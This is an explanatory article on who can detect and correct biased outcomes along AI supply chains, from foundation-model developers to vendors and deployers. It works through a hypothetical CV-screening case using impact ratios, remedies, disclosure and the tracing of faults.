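# Who Can Fix Harms Caused by AI Models: Responsibility from Foundation-Model Developers to Deployers

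## Who stands between a foundation model and the person it affects?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most organisations that use a foundation model did not train it. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product on people who may never learn that a model was involved. If the product treats some of those people unfairly, the organisation that sees the harm may be unable to correct it, and the law may hold a different one responsible. Researchers use the term "AI supply chain", or "model supply chain", for the organisations, models, data and services that together produce such a system.

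### From training to product

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The weights start out random. To train the model, the developer runs text from web pages, books and other sources through it, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After enough repetitions, the weights reflect patterns in the text, including grammar, facts and its writers' habits, such as which occupations they associate with men.

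The developer then trains the model further on smaller sets of examples, which usually consist of good answers to questions and of judgements about which of two answers is better. This turns a program that continues text into one that follows instructions.

Other organisations can adapt a foundation model. Some fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Many leave the weights unchanged and write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's input. They also add ordinary software around the model to fetch documents, filter outputs or turn a score into a decision.

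### The roles, and who fills them

In a hypothetical case, an employer buys a CV-screening product from a vendor that built it on another company's language model. Later sections return to this example.

| Role | What it does | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Collects, licenses or labels material for training | Firms that sold text and human ratings to the model's developer |
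| Model developer | Trains the foundation model and releases it or sells access | The company behind the language model |
| Host | Runs the model on its own computers and returns outputs | The developer itself, or a cloud company |
| Application builder | Adapts the model or builds it into a product | The vendor of the screening product |
| Deployer | Uses the product in its own work | The employer |
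| Affected person | Is the subject of the system's decision or its audience | The applicant |

The applicant is not a customer of anyone in this table. She has no contract with the vendor or the developer, and she did not choose the product.

Real chains are longer and more tangled. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started with 36 large model providers and extracted relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. It found about 9,700 organisations, or roughly 4,500 after dropping those that hardly appeared. They include data suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor, hosts such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, and model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The paper calls an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and calls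 the recipient downstream. The map omits private deals and covers the big model providers most densely, so it is probably least informative about the employers, hospitals and small software firms furthest downstream.

One firm can hold several roles. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. A cloud company may also train models and sell applications, and an employer with enough engineers could build its own screening tool, making it both application builder and deployer. Data from users often goes back upstream to improve the model, which is why Cen and colleagues prefer to think of a network rather than a one-way flow.

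### API access and open weights

How a developer releases a model determines how much of it others can access or change. With access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another, the model stays on its host's computers. The vendor sends a CV with instructions and gets back text or a score, but never holds the weights. Some hosts let customers fine-tune the model through the API, but the host does the training and keeps the altered model.

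An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The screening vendor could keep a copy on its own machines, retrain it and use the same version for years, and the developer could not recall it. Open weights don't always come with open training data, so a vendor may be free to change every weight without knowing what text the model was trained on. A cloud company can also combine the two arrangements by hosting an open-weight model and selling API access to it.

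Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, name EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI as organisations that release complete models, and OpenAI as one that restricts access to an API. They also warn that when an organisation depends on someone else's model, an upstream update can introduce a new bias into its product without the organisation knowing or being able to reverse it. A vendor with its own copy of the weights avoids unexpected updates but also misses any improvements the developer makes.

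### The hiring case in numbers

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the employer. The vendor's product sends the text of each CV to the language model with instructions to score it against the job description, then shortlists the applicants whose scores exceed a cut-off. It shortlists 300 men and 210 women.

The selection rates are 30% and 21%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the impact ratio:

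0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has a benchmark for this number called the four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Here the threshold is 24%, or 240 women, and the product selected 30 fewer.

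The rule is looser than its name suggests. A ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small. If ten men and ten women applied and the product picked three men and two women, the ratio would be 0.67, but the employer could learn almost nothing from it. With 1,000 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as nine percentage points only about four times in a million. A ratio above 0.80 can also count if the difference is significant both statistically and practically. If the product picked 250 of the 1,000 women, the ratio would be 0.83, yet chance would produce such a gap only slightly more than once in a hundred times. The agencies also look first at the whole selection process, and usually leave a single step, such as the shortlist, alone if the final outcome shows no adverse impact.

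The ratio is evidence, but people who build models sometimes treat it as more than that. Raghavan and Kim (2026) describe how computer scientists trying to make models fair have adopted the four-fifths rule as a measure of compliance with discrimination law. One reason for care is that quite different situations can produce similar ratios. In their example, 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit, so the ratio is 0.74, slightly better than in the hiring case. But the Black applicants miss out more than three times as often as the white applicants (33% against 10%), while the women in the hiring case miss out only 1.13 times as often as the men.

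Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats or represents groups of people that is unjustified in the particular use, so a gap alone does not establish bias. A gap might be justified if the job needed a licence that fewer of the women held. In the invented case, though, the men and women are equally qualified, and nothing about the job explains the difference.

The federal government is moving to withdraw the guideline. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw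 Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not repeal the part of Title VII on disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but disadvantage a group. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims, and the calculation would still be useful even without the 0.80 threshold.

### Four responses to the harm

"Fixing" the harm could mean recourse, repair, reparation or prevention, which Hopkins and colleagues treat as distinct. The conclusion about the hiring case is different for each.

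Hopkins and colleagues use "recourse" to mean halting the harm, though elsewhere in the AI literature it usually means the steps a person can take to get a decision reversed. The employer can halt the harm quickly by switching the product off and having its staff read the CVs. Hopkins and colleagues allow that the harmed party may also be able to halt a harm, but a rejected applicant cannot, because she sees only her own rejection and not the ratio.

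Repair means correcting the harm to try to return the harmed party to her earlier position. If the job is still open, the employer can put all 1,490 rejected applications through a sound process and add the people it should have shortlisted. Once someone has taken the job, this is mostly no longer possible. Hopkins and colleagues also use "repair" for an update that makes a faulty model work better. The distinction matters in hiring because a better model helps next year's applicants but not the women the product has already turned down.

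Reparation means compensation. If women had been shortlisted at the men's rate, 300 would have made the list, so the bias kept about 90 women off it. The ratio can't identify which of the 790 rejected women they were, and most people on a shortlist don't get the job. A payment would therefore have to be for a lost chance, which is harder to value than a lost salary. The employer may also want compensation, perhaps a refund from the vendor.

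To try to prevent the harm, the vendor could test the product on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, or the employer could compute the impact ratio on a trial batch before it sends any rejections.

According to Hopkins and colleagues, a remedy must be technically and legally achievable, and the parties whose help it needs must agree to it or face enough pressure to go along. They illustrate this with an invented example. A company updates its voice-to-text model, which improves overall but gets worse at certain medical terms when doctors with some accents dictate them. The errors enter patients' records, and a second company's model, which uses the records to estimate the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), becomes less accurate. Several hospitals drop the sepsis model. Its maker could stop using dictated notes or ask for the old voice-to-text model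 back, but only if it traces the fault, and it may not know that the voice-to-text company exists. A hospital that switches to a rival sepsis model gains nothing if the rival relies on the same transcripts.

Hopkins and colleagues expect repair to be more feasible where one firm owns the whole sequence, since that firm controls every part. But they expect compensation to be less likely, because the firm has little incentive to admit fault and can blame the way the hospital set the product up. These predictions come from reasoning about stylised markets, not from real disputes, though the incentives described are easy to recognise.

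### Cause, correction and answerability

Three questions run together in most arguments about such cases: who caused the harm, who can correct it, and who must answer for it.

In the hiring case, the cause might be the text that the developer used for training. It might also be the vendor's instructions or the employer's job description, if either told the model to reward unbroken employment and so led it to mark down women who had taken maternity leave. The party that caused the harm may not be the one that can correct it. The employer can stop using the product today whatever the cause, but a vendor with only API access cannot edit the model's weights, even if it knows they are the cause. A court or regulator may hold the employer responsible simply because the employer made the decision.

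An answer to one question does not settle the others. The developer may never see a shortlist, even if its model is the source of the bias, and the employer may be liable for the bias without being able to fix it. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, Brown (2023) warns that some companies dealing directly with customers will not have the power, access or capability to address every risk. They need a way to pass problems back to the supplier best placed to fix them.

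Answering for a harm is also broader than paying for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people frequently conflate responsibility with liability, and focusing on who must compensate leaves out much that is useful in the idea of responsibility. The entry credits the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, among others, with shifting attention to answerability. In a 1996 essay on computerised societies, Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability. The first was the "problem of many hands", which is that when many people and organisations produce a system together, it is hard to attribute moral responsibility for the outcome to any of them. Nissenbaum was writing about software that teams and companies built together. In an AI supply chain, the work is divided among separate firms, and each can plausibly say the fault lies elsewhere.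 The vendor can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame the way the vendor integrated it. Hopkins and colleagues describe people with a complaint passing from one support desk to the next without redress.

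## What can each party change to correct a harm?

The developer, the vendor and the employer in the hiring case can change the system at different points. A model-level fix changes the model's weights or its internal computation. A system-level fix changes something around the model, such as the instructions it receives or how the employer uses its scores. A model-level fix by the developer can reach every product built on later versions of the model. Most organisations further down the chain can only make system-level fixes.

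### Training data and objectives

The developer chooses the training text. If that text describes engineers as men far more often than as women, the developer can remove some of it, add text with more women engineers, or give some sources more weight, and then retrain the model. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually make such changes in the next model. Nobody downstream can make these changes, because even a vendor with open weights can only train the model on additional text, not remove a source from the original training.

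It is unclear how much careful data selection would help. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) write that researchers still poorly understand how training data shapes fairness in later applications. They argue that developers should deal with egregious cases, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. Beyond such cases, they argue, whether data is representative depends on how the model is used, which the developer of a general model often doesn't know. They see the same difficulty in the European Union's AI Act. An early draft required the data behind high-risk systems to be complete and free of errors, but the final version requires this only "to the best extent possible".

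The developer also chooses the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. For a language model this starts as the error in predicting the next token. To discourage different treatment of men and women, the developer can add a penalty:

total error = prediction error + λ × gap

The gap might be the average difference in the model's scores between pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to shrink the gap. If λ is zero, the gap has no effect on training.

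Someone has to define the gap for a particular use, but a foundation model has thousands of uses. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model altered to never produce racially discriminatory language. It might be useless for finding racial covenants in old property deeds, the clauses that stopped people of certain races from owning or occupying a house.

A firm that trains a small model for one task can correct bias more easily. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues trained models on data from 528 people for an experiment on hiring and lending. They first tried a standard toolkit for reducing bias, but struggled to protect both gender and nationality at once. They then made "fair" versions by leaving out both characteristics, and the hiring model's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 84.5%.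 A language model that reads CVs has no gender column to leave out, and it can infer an applicant's sex from a first name, a women's football team or a period of maternity leave.

### Fine-tuning

The vendor could collect several thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, give both CVs in each pair the same score, and train the model on them. Each pair would shift the weights slightly towards producing equal scores.

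With open weights, the vendor can choose its own fine-tuning objective and try methods that alter the model's internals directly. With hosted fine-tuning, it can use only the settings the host offers, and with plain API access it can't fine-tune the model. The employer normally gets only the finished product, though it may have the most relevant examples.

Poor examples can make things worse. If the vendor trains on the employer's past decisions, the model learns whatever preferences the employer's managers had. Something like this may have happened at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose software recommends candidates to its recruiters. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that the software consistently under-recommended women. They suggest it may have learned this from a period when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photos. Jobindex removed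 both from the search results in 2021, but did not retrain the software during the 27 months of the study.

Fine-tuning can lessen or worsen problems in the original model, according to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. Even when fine-tuning corrects a problem, it does so only in the vendor's version of the model, and further training may undo the correction.

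### System prompts

The vendor's easiest option is to rewrite its instructions to the model, for example by adding a line to the system prompt telling it to disregard career breaks and the applicant's sex. The model computes its output from the prompt and the CV together, so new instructions can change the score while the weights stay the same. The vendor can make or reverse this change in minutes. But a model may follow an instruction only partly, and the associations it learned in training remain in its weights.

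System prompts can also introduce bias. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models, a smaller and a larger one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told each model that its user fit one of 50 descriptions, such as "Christian", "socialist" or "woman", and put this information either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. In other conditions, they only hinted at the person's identity through tastes and habits, or left it out.

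In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group, the researchers subtracted the least negative score across audiences from the most negative. They averaged these ranges over all the groups, so a high average means the model described the same people very differently depending on who was asking. The table shows the average with the identity in the system prompt minus the average with it in the user's message.

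| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

The system prompt produced a wider range than the user's message in every model except GPT-4o-mini, where the difference was negligible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain a status quo of inequality and exploitation when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but the model wrote a bland paragraph about people who draw on ideas from both left and right when the same information was in the user's message.

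The second experiment was closer to hiring. In each of 40 scenarios, the models ranked four cases, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant. Neumann and colleagues compared these rankings with a baseline in which the prompt left out the user's identity. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message. When the prompts only hinted at identity, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hint was in the user's message.

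It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from position, because the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. The study also gives no impact ratio, because the identity belonged to the person asking, not to the people in the ranking. The models date from 2024, so the sizes of the differences may not hold for current ones. Still, a sentence about the audience changed rankings that had nothing to do with the audience, so the vendor has good reason to repeat its tests whenever it edits a prompt.

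The developer can put its system prompt before the vendor's, and the vendor may let the employer add instructions too. Neumann and colleagues point out that each party typically sees only its own contribution. Asking the model may not reveal the rest, because some prompts instruct it to keep its rules secret. In its suggested prompt for customers of its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft calls the rules "confidential and permanent".

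Suppose the employer types that it prefers candidates with unbroken employment. This contradicts the vendor's line about career breaks, but the employer can't see that line, and the vendor may never read what the employer typed. If the vendor runs an open-weight model itself, it at least knows that no outside host has added a prompt.

### Retrieved documents and output filters

Many products search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt. The screening product might fetch the CVs of people who have done well in the job, to show the model what the employer wants. If nearly all of those people are men, the model may favour applicants whose careers resemble men's. The vendor or the employer can replace those CVs without access to the model. The vendor can also remove names and pronouns from applicants' CVs before the model processes them. Neither change alters how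 the model itself treats the remaining details, such as a career break, which can still suggest an applicant's gender.

An output filter is a program that checks what the model produces before anyone acts on it. A host may run its own filters, which the vendor can add to but often can't remove. The vendor could block any written assessment that mentions pregnancy or children. It could also score every CV a second time with the applicant's sex switched, and send the CV to a human reader if the two scores differ. The second scoring would double the number of requests to the model.

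Simpler filters are weak against this kind of bias because they check one output at a time. A score of 62 looks the same whether or not the applicant's sex lowered it. The gap between men's and women's scores shows up only when someone compares many applicants.

### Decision thresholds

The vendor usually sets a default cut-off for the scores, which the employer may be able to change in the product's settings.

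Suppose the employer lowers the cut-off for everyone, so that 500 of the 1,000 men and 420 of the 1,000 women pass:

0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84

The ratio rose from 0.70 to above four-fifths. But the employer's staff now have to review 920 people instead of 510, and the model's ranking has not changed. If they review people in order of score and stop after 510, they will have reviewed only the original 300 men and 210 women.

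Other measures hardly improve. The gap in selection rates narrows from nine percentage points to eight. Women now miss the cut-off 1.16 times as often as men (58% against 50%), slightly worse than the earlier 1.13. The ratio of selection rates rises largely because both rates rise, and it would reach 1.00 if everybody passed the cut-off. The change does help the 210 additional women who get through, if the people reading their CVs pay little attention to the scores.

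The employer could just as easily set a separate cut-off for women, lowering it until 300 women passed, which would give a ratio of 1.00 and a shortlist of 600. In the United States, however, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars this for employment tests. Under the provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42, § 2000e–2*, an employer may not "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" such tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids adjusting the scores, so the vendor could not get round it by adding points to the women's results. The reason for the ban is that a man and a woman with the same score could otherwise get different outcomes because of their sex.

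The section does not specify whether a language model's score for a CV is an "employment related test". An employer would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty, because the section also generally makes it unlawful for sex to be a motivating factor in an employment practice, and it prohibits practices with a disparate impact that the employer can't justify. The employer therefore needs to narrow the gap without treating applicants differently by sex, for example by asking the vendor to stop scoring any applicant higher for unbroken employment.

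### Human review

The employer can have someone read the CVs and overrule the product. That person needs time and authority, but no access to the model. Human review is also common. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without it.

Wilson and colleagues then ran the best controlled experiment so far on whether such reviewers correct a biased recommendation in hiring. They recruited 528 people in the United States to screen candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two were qualified white men, and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was an unqualified man, included to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Anyone who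 didn't choose him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. For "moderate" bias, they copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates, or reversed those rates. For "severe" bias, the simulated AI recommended candidates from only one group.

Without AI recommendations, participants screening for high-status jobs favoured white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the AI was moderately biased towards white candidates, almost exactly matching the AI's own 74%, and to 90% when it was severely biased. With moderate and severe bias against white candidates, the figures were 25% and 9%. Participants resisted the blatant, severe bias a little, but hardly resisted the more realistic, moderate bias at all. Some participants changed their choices after seeing recommendations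 they thought were poor, and previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

The set-up probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI to break a tie, and they weren't hiring anyone for real. All the candidates were men, so the result doesn't carry over directly to bias against women.

Taking an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, looks like a weaker remedy for hiring bias than publicized. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% among participants who took the test first. In the paper, none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. In the rounds with Asian candidates, the shift came from participants choosing fewer of them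 for low-status jobs.

Professionals follow AI less closely, but AI can still change the outcome. Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants, and paid them according to how well one of their choices performed. One group had no AI, another had the "fair" model, and a third had a model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

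*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the EU Policy Lab, the European Commission body that ran the study, recommends giving reviewers data on their own decisions and possible biases. Participants in the study chose between applicants, first without AI and then with ratings from a fair or a discriminatory model. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet they favoured women without AI, neither sex with the fair model, and men with the discriminatory model. They followed the two models equally, despite a warning. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

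Checking reviewers' accuracy may not reveal the problem. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separately measures how well people can tell good cases from bad ones and how much evidence they want before saying yes. Showing them a recommendation made them want less evidence but didn't make them any better at telling the cases apart.

The Jobindex study is more encouraging. For each job, Jobindex's recruiters see a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore, and then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of available women who got through each stage and divided it by the share of available men. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top candidates and 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from its list. It rose to 0.85 after they added candidates from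 their own searches. These ratios count everyone in the database as available, whatever their qualifications, so part of the remaining gap may reflect which jobs employers were advertising. That can't explain the improvement, because all three ratios cover the same jobs.

Three differences may explain why these recruiters did better than the participants in the American experiment. They couldn't see candidates' names or gender, they were responsible for the final list, and they could look for people the AI had missed. The last difference matters in the hiring case because, if the employer's staff read only the 510 shortlisted CVs, they can't reinstate any of the women the product rejected, and could equalise the numbers only by removing 90 men. They also need to read some of the 1,490 rejected CVs, preferably before seeing the scores. Reading all of them would take about 25 hours at a minute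 each, which is roughly the time Wilson and colleagues allowed.

### Withdrawal from use

The employer can switch the product off, the vendor can stop supplying it, and the developer or host can shut off the API. Shutting off the API would also disable every other product that relies on it, including those that work well. The developer of an open-weight model can only stop distributing new copies.

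The product's replacement may be no better. A rival product might use the same model, and Raman and colleagues warn that when many systems share a model, the same flaw can affect a person in one application after another. Human readers have biases too. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians. At Jobindex, recruiters who skipped the AI's recommendations had a ratio of 0.81, which was better than the AI alone but below the 0.85 of those who used both.

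### Who can use which means

The table assumes that the developer hosts its own API and that the employer buys a finished product. The applicant isn't in the table because she can't use any of these means.

| Means | Model developer | Vendor with API access | Vendor with hosted fine-tuning | Vendor with open weights | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | Yes | No | No | No | No |
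| Training objective | Yes | No | Only the host's settings | Yes, for further training | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | No | Yes, on the host's computers | Yes | No, but can supply examples |
| Direct changes to the model's internals | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| System prompt | Its own part | Its own part | Its own part | Everything except the employer's part | Its own part, if the product allows it |
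| Retrieved documents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Those it supplies |
| Output filters | Yes, on its API | Can add its own | Can add its own | Yes | Can check the final output |
| Decision threshold | No | Sets the default | Sets the default | Sets the default | Yes, if the product allows it |
| Human review | No | Designs what reviewers see | Designs what reviewers see | Designs what reviewers see | Yes |
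| Withdrawal from use | Can close its API but not recall downloaded weights | Can stop supplying the product | Can stop supplying the product | Can stop supplying the product | Can stop using the product |

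## Why is it hard to tell which part of the chain caused a harm?

In the hiring case, an impact ratio of 0.70 could result from the language model, the vendor's prompt, a lopsided set of retrieved CVs, or a job description that rewards unbroken employment. Rewriting the prompt may do little good if the bias comes from the model, and replacing the model may be needlessly expensive if the bias comes from the prompt. Finding the cause requires information that different firms hold, and some that nobody has.

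### Complexity and secrecy

Suppose the vendor asks the developer whether the training text included old recruitment records. The developer chose the text, so it can probably answer, but it may prefer not to. If the vendor then asks why the model gave a particular CV a score of 62, the developer can't fully answer even if it wants to. The model computes the score through billions of multiplications and additions, and no single weight represents a career break or an applicant's sex. Anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation and still not know why the score was 62 rather than 65.

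Secrecy and complexity are both forms of opacity, but they have different remedies. A law, a contract or a customer with enough bargaining power can end secrecy. Overcoming complexity requires research on how models work, or experiments that change one thing and measure the effect. People who call a model a "black box" often mean both, which makes secrecy look as unavoidable as complexity.

Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the software around a model can remain a black box even when the model's weights are public.

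### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see along the chain. A firm generally knows who it deals with directly, and perhaps who those firms deal with in turn. Further along the chain, it may not know who is involved or what data passes between them.

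The employer knows the vendor and may know which developer's language model it uses, but is unlikely to know which firm supplied the human ratings that the developer used in training. The applicant may know only the employer. The developer knows that the vendor is a customer, but perhaps not that the vendor screens CVs, and it has probably never heard of the employer.

This undermines risk assessment, which many laws and policies rely on. To judge a system's risk, someone has to know both how its makers built it and how its users apply it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no party knows enough about both. The chain may also change from one use to the next, because a product can send data to different services depending on an earlier result. The full list of firms involved may be clear only after the product has produced its output.

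A harm can also arise when no single component has an obvious defect. Neumann and Singh imagine a company's mental health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combination as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to a crisis. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report. Testing the language model alone would probably reveal nothing wrong, since its response was sensible given its input. The overreaction would show up in a test of the whole chatbot, but that test wouldn't necessarily reveal what caused it.

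Cobbe and colleagues suggest several ways to see further along the chain, such as tracking data as it moves between firms, or making AI hosts find out what their customers do, as banks must. They concede that checks on customers reveal only a step or two of the chain. They also cite a ruling by the EU's highest court that people have a right to know who received their personal data. But a firm that doesn't know the recipients can name categories of recipient instead, so a job applicant might learn only that her CV went to "technology providers".

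Public maps of the links between organisations could also help. Cen and colleagues consider such mapping a necessary step towards accountability, and their database describes each link in a sentence and cites the source document. The employer might learn from it that the vendor buys from a certain developer, but not which version of the model scored a CV in March.

Even the companies involved often lack the records needed to trace a harm to its source. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov, reports that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but often not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. Because hosts also update and replace their models, it can be impossible to establish which configuration produced a disputed result.

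### What developers disclose

The most detailed measure of developers' secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

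| Area | Questions | Average points | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model's properties, risks and release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Its distribution, use and monitoring | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

The average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the drop from 2024 overstates how much disclosure declined. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. Also, only seven of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted submitted a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training, but did not in 2025.

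Companies disclose least about the resources behind their models, and training data is among the most opaque topics. This makes it harder for a vendor to trace a bias to the training text. Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model. One criterion in that group is whether the developer discloses which other models its own derives from. A vendor using one of these models may therefore depend on a supplier it doesn't know about, and have no reason to look for biases from that supplier's model.

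Companies that release their weights score higher on transparency on average, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26. IBM scored 95, which suggests that much of the secrecy at other companies is a choice. Wan and colleagues similarly attribute the spread in scores mainly to how much each company prioritizes transparency.

A high score does not mean that a model is fair, or that a customer could trace a fault in it. The index also covers only public information, and a large customer may get more under a contract. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on sharing information privately. That could help a regulator investigate the hiring case, but the applicant would not get the information.

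### Components that blend

Even with perfect disclosure, the vendor would have to work out what each component contributed. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) studies this problem by drawing the chain as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a component (a model or dataset), and an arrow runs from one component to another if someone used the first to make the second. A model's parents are the components with arrows leading directly into it. Its ancestors are its parents and everything further back along the arrows. If the vendor fine-tunes a language model on a set of CVs, the parents of the new model are the language model and the CVs. The developer's training text is a more distant ancestor.

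The graph helps define several problems precisely. A hidden interaction is a link between ancestors too far back for a firm to see. Suppose the vendor buys its set of CVs from a data company, and many of them come from the same websites as the developer's training text. The fine-tuned model may then be overconfident about applicants who resemble those in the duplicated CVs, and the vendor has no reason to check. Control is "dispersed" if a supplier can make a change that the firm cannot reverse by adjusting its own part. The paper's second case study looks at one such constraint. The graph can also contain loops, as when applicants write CVs with a language model and the developer later trains a new version on those CVs.

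Faults are hard to trace mainly because the components of an AI system blend together. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues compare them to the ingredients of a blended soup. Lego bricks, by contrast, keep their shape and colour when joined, so a faulty one is easy to find. Formally, the chain is non-modular if two different sets of components could produce exactly the same final behaviour.

Suppose an applicant loses six points for a career break. The language model might deduct three points, which the vendor's software then doubles. Or the model might deduct all six, and the software make no change. The final scores are identical, so testing the finished product would not distinguish the two cases.

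Neumann and Singh add that some chains are more like a salad, from which a cook can remove an ingredient. The vendor can delete a prompt, a filter or a retrieved document. But nobody can remove a website from a trained model this way, because training on it slightly changed a vast number of weights that other text also changed.

### Passing explanations down the chain

If the vendor can't see inside its suppliers' models, perhaps the suppliers could explain them. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues test this idea in their first case study. They imagine a hiring tool whose maker must explain each decision but can't directly access the models its suppliers use to process CVs and reference letters. Each supplier explains its own model, and the maker combines the explanations.

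The study uses local linear explanations, which describe how a model behaves near one particular input. To produce one, a firm takes an applicant's data, changes it slightly in many random ways and records how the output changes. It then fits the linear rule that best predicts those changes. For a model g and an input z, the rule is the set of weights W that brings W·δu as close as possible, in average squared error, to

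g(z + δu) − g(z)

where u is a random direction and δ controls the size of the change. For very small changes, W is the derivative of the model's output. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, works in roughly this way.

Since these explanations approximate derivatives, firms can combine them using the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies the effects along the chain. Suppose a supplier rates how continuous each applicant's employment has been, and each month out of work lowers the rating by 0.4. The vendor's software adds three points to the final score for each point of that rating. Each month out of work therefore lowers the final score by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points.

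In practice, each firm estimates its explanation from a limited number of trials, so the estimate always has some error. If both firms overstate their effects by 10%, the combined estimate is 3.3 × 0.44 ≈ 1.45 points, which is 21% too high. If five firms each overstated their effects by 10%, it would be 61% too high.

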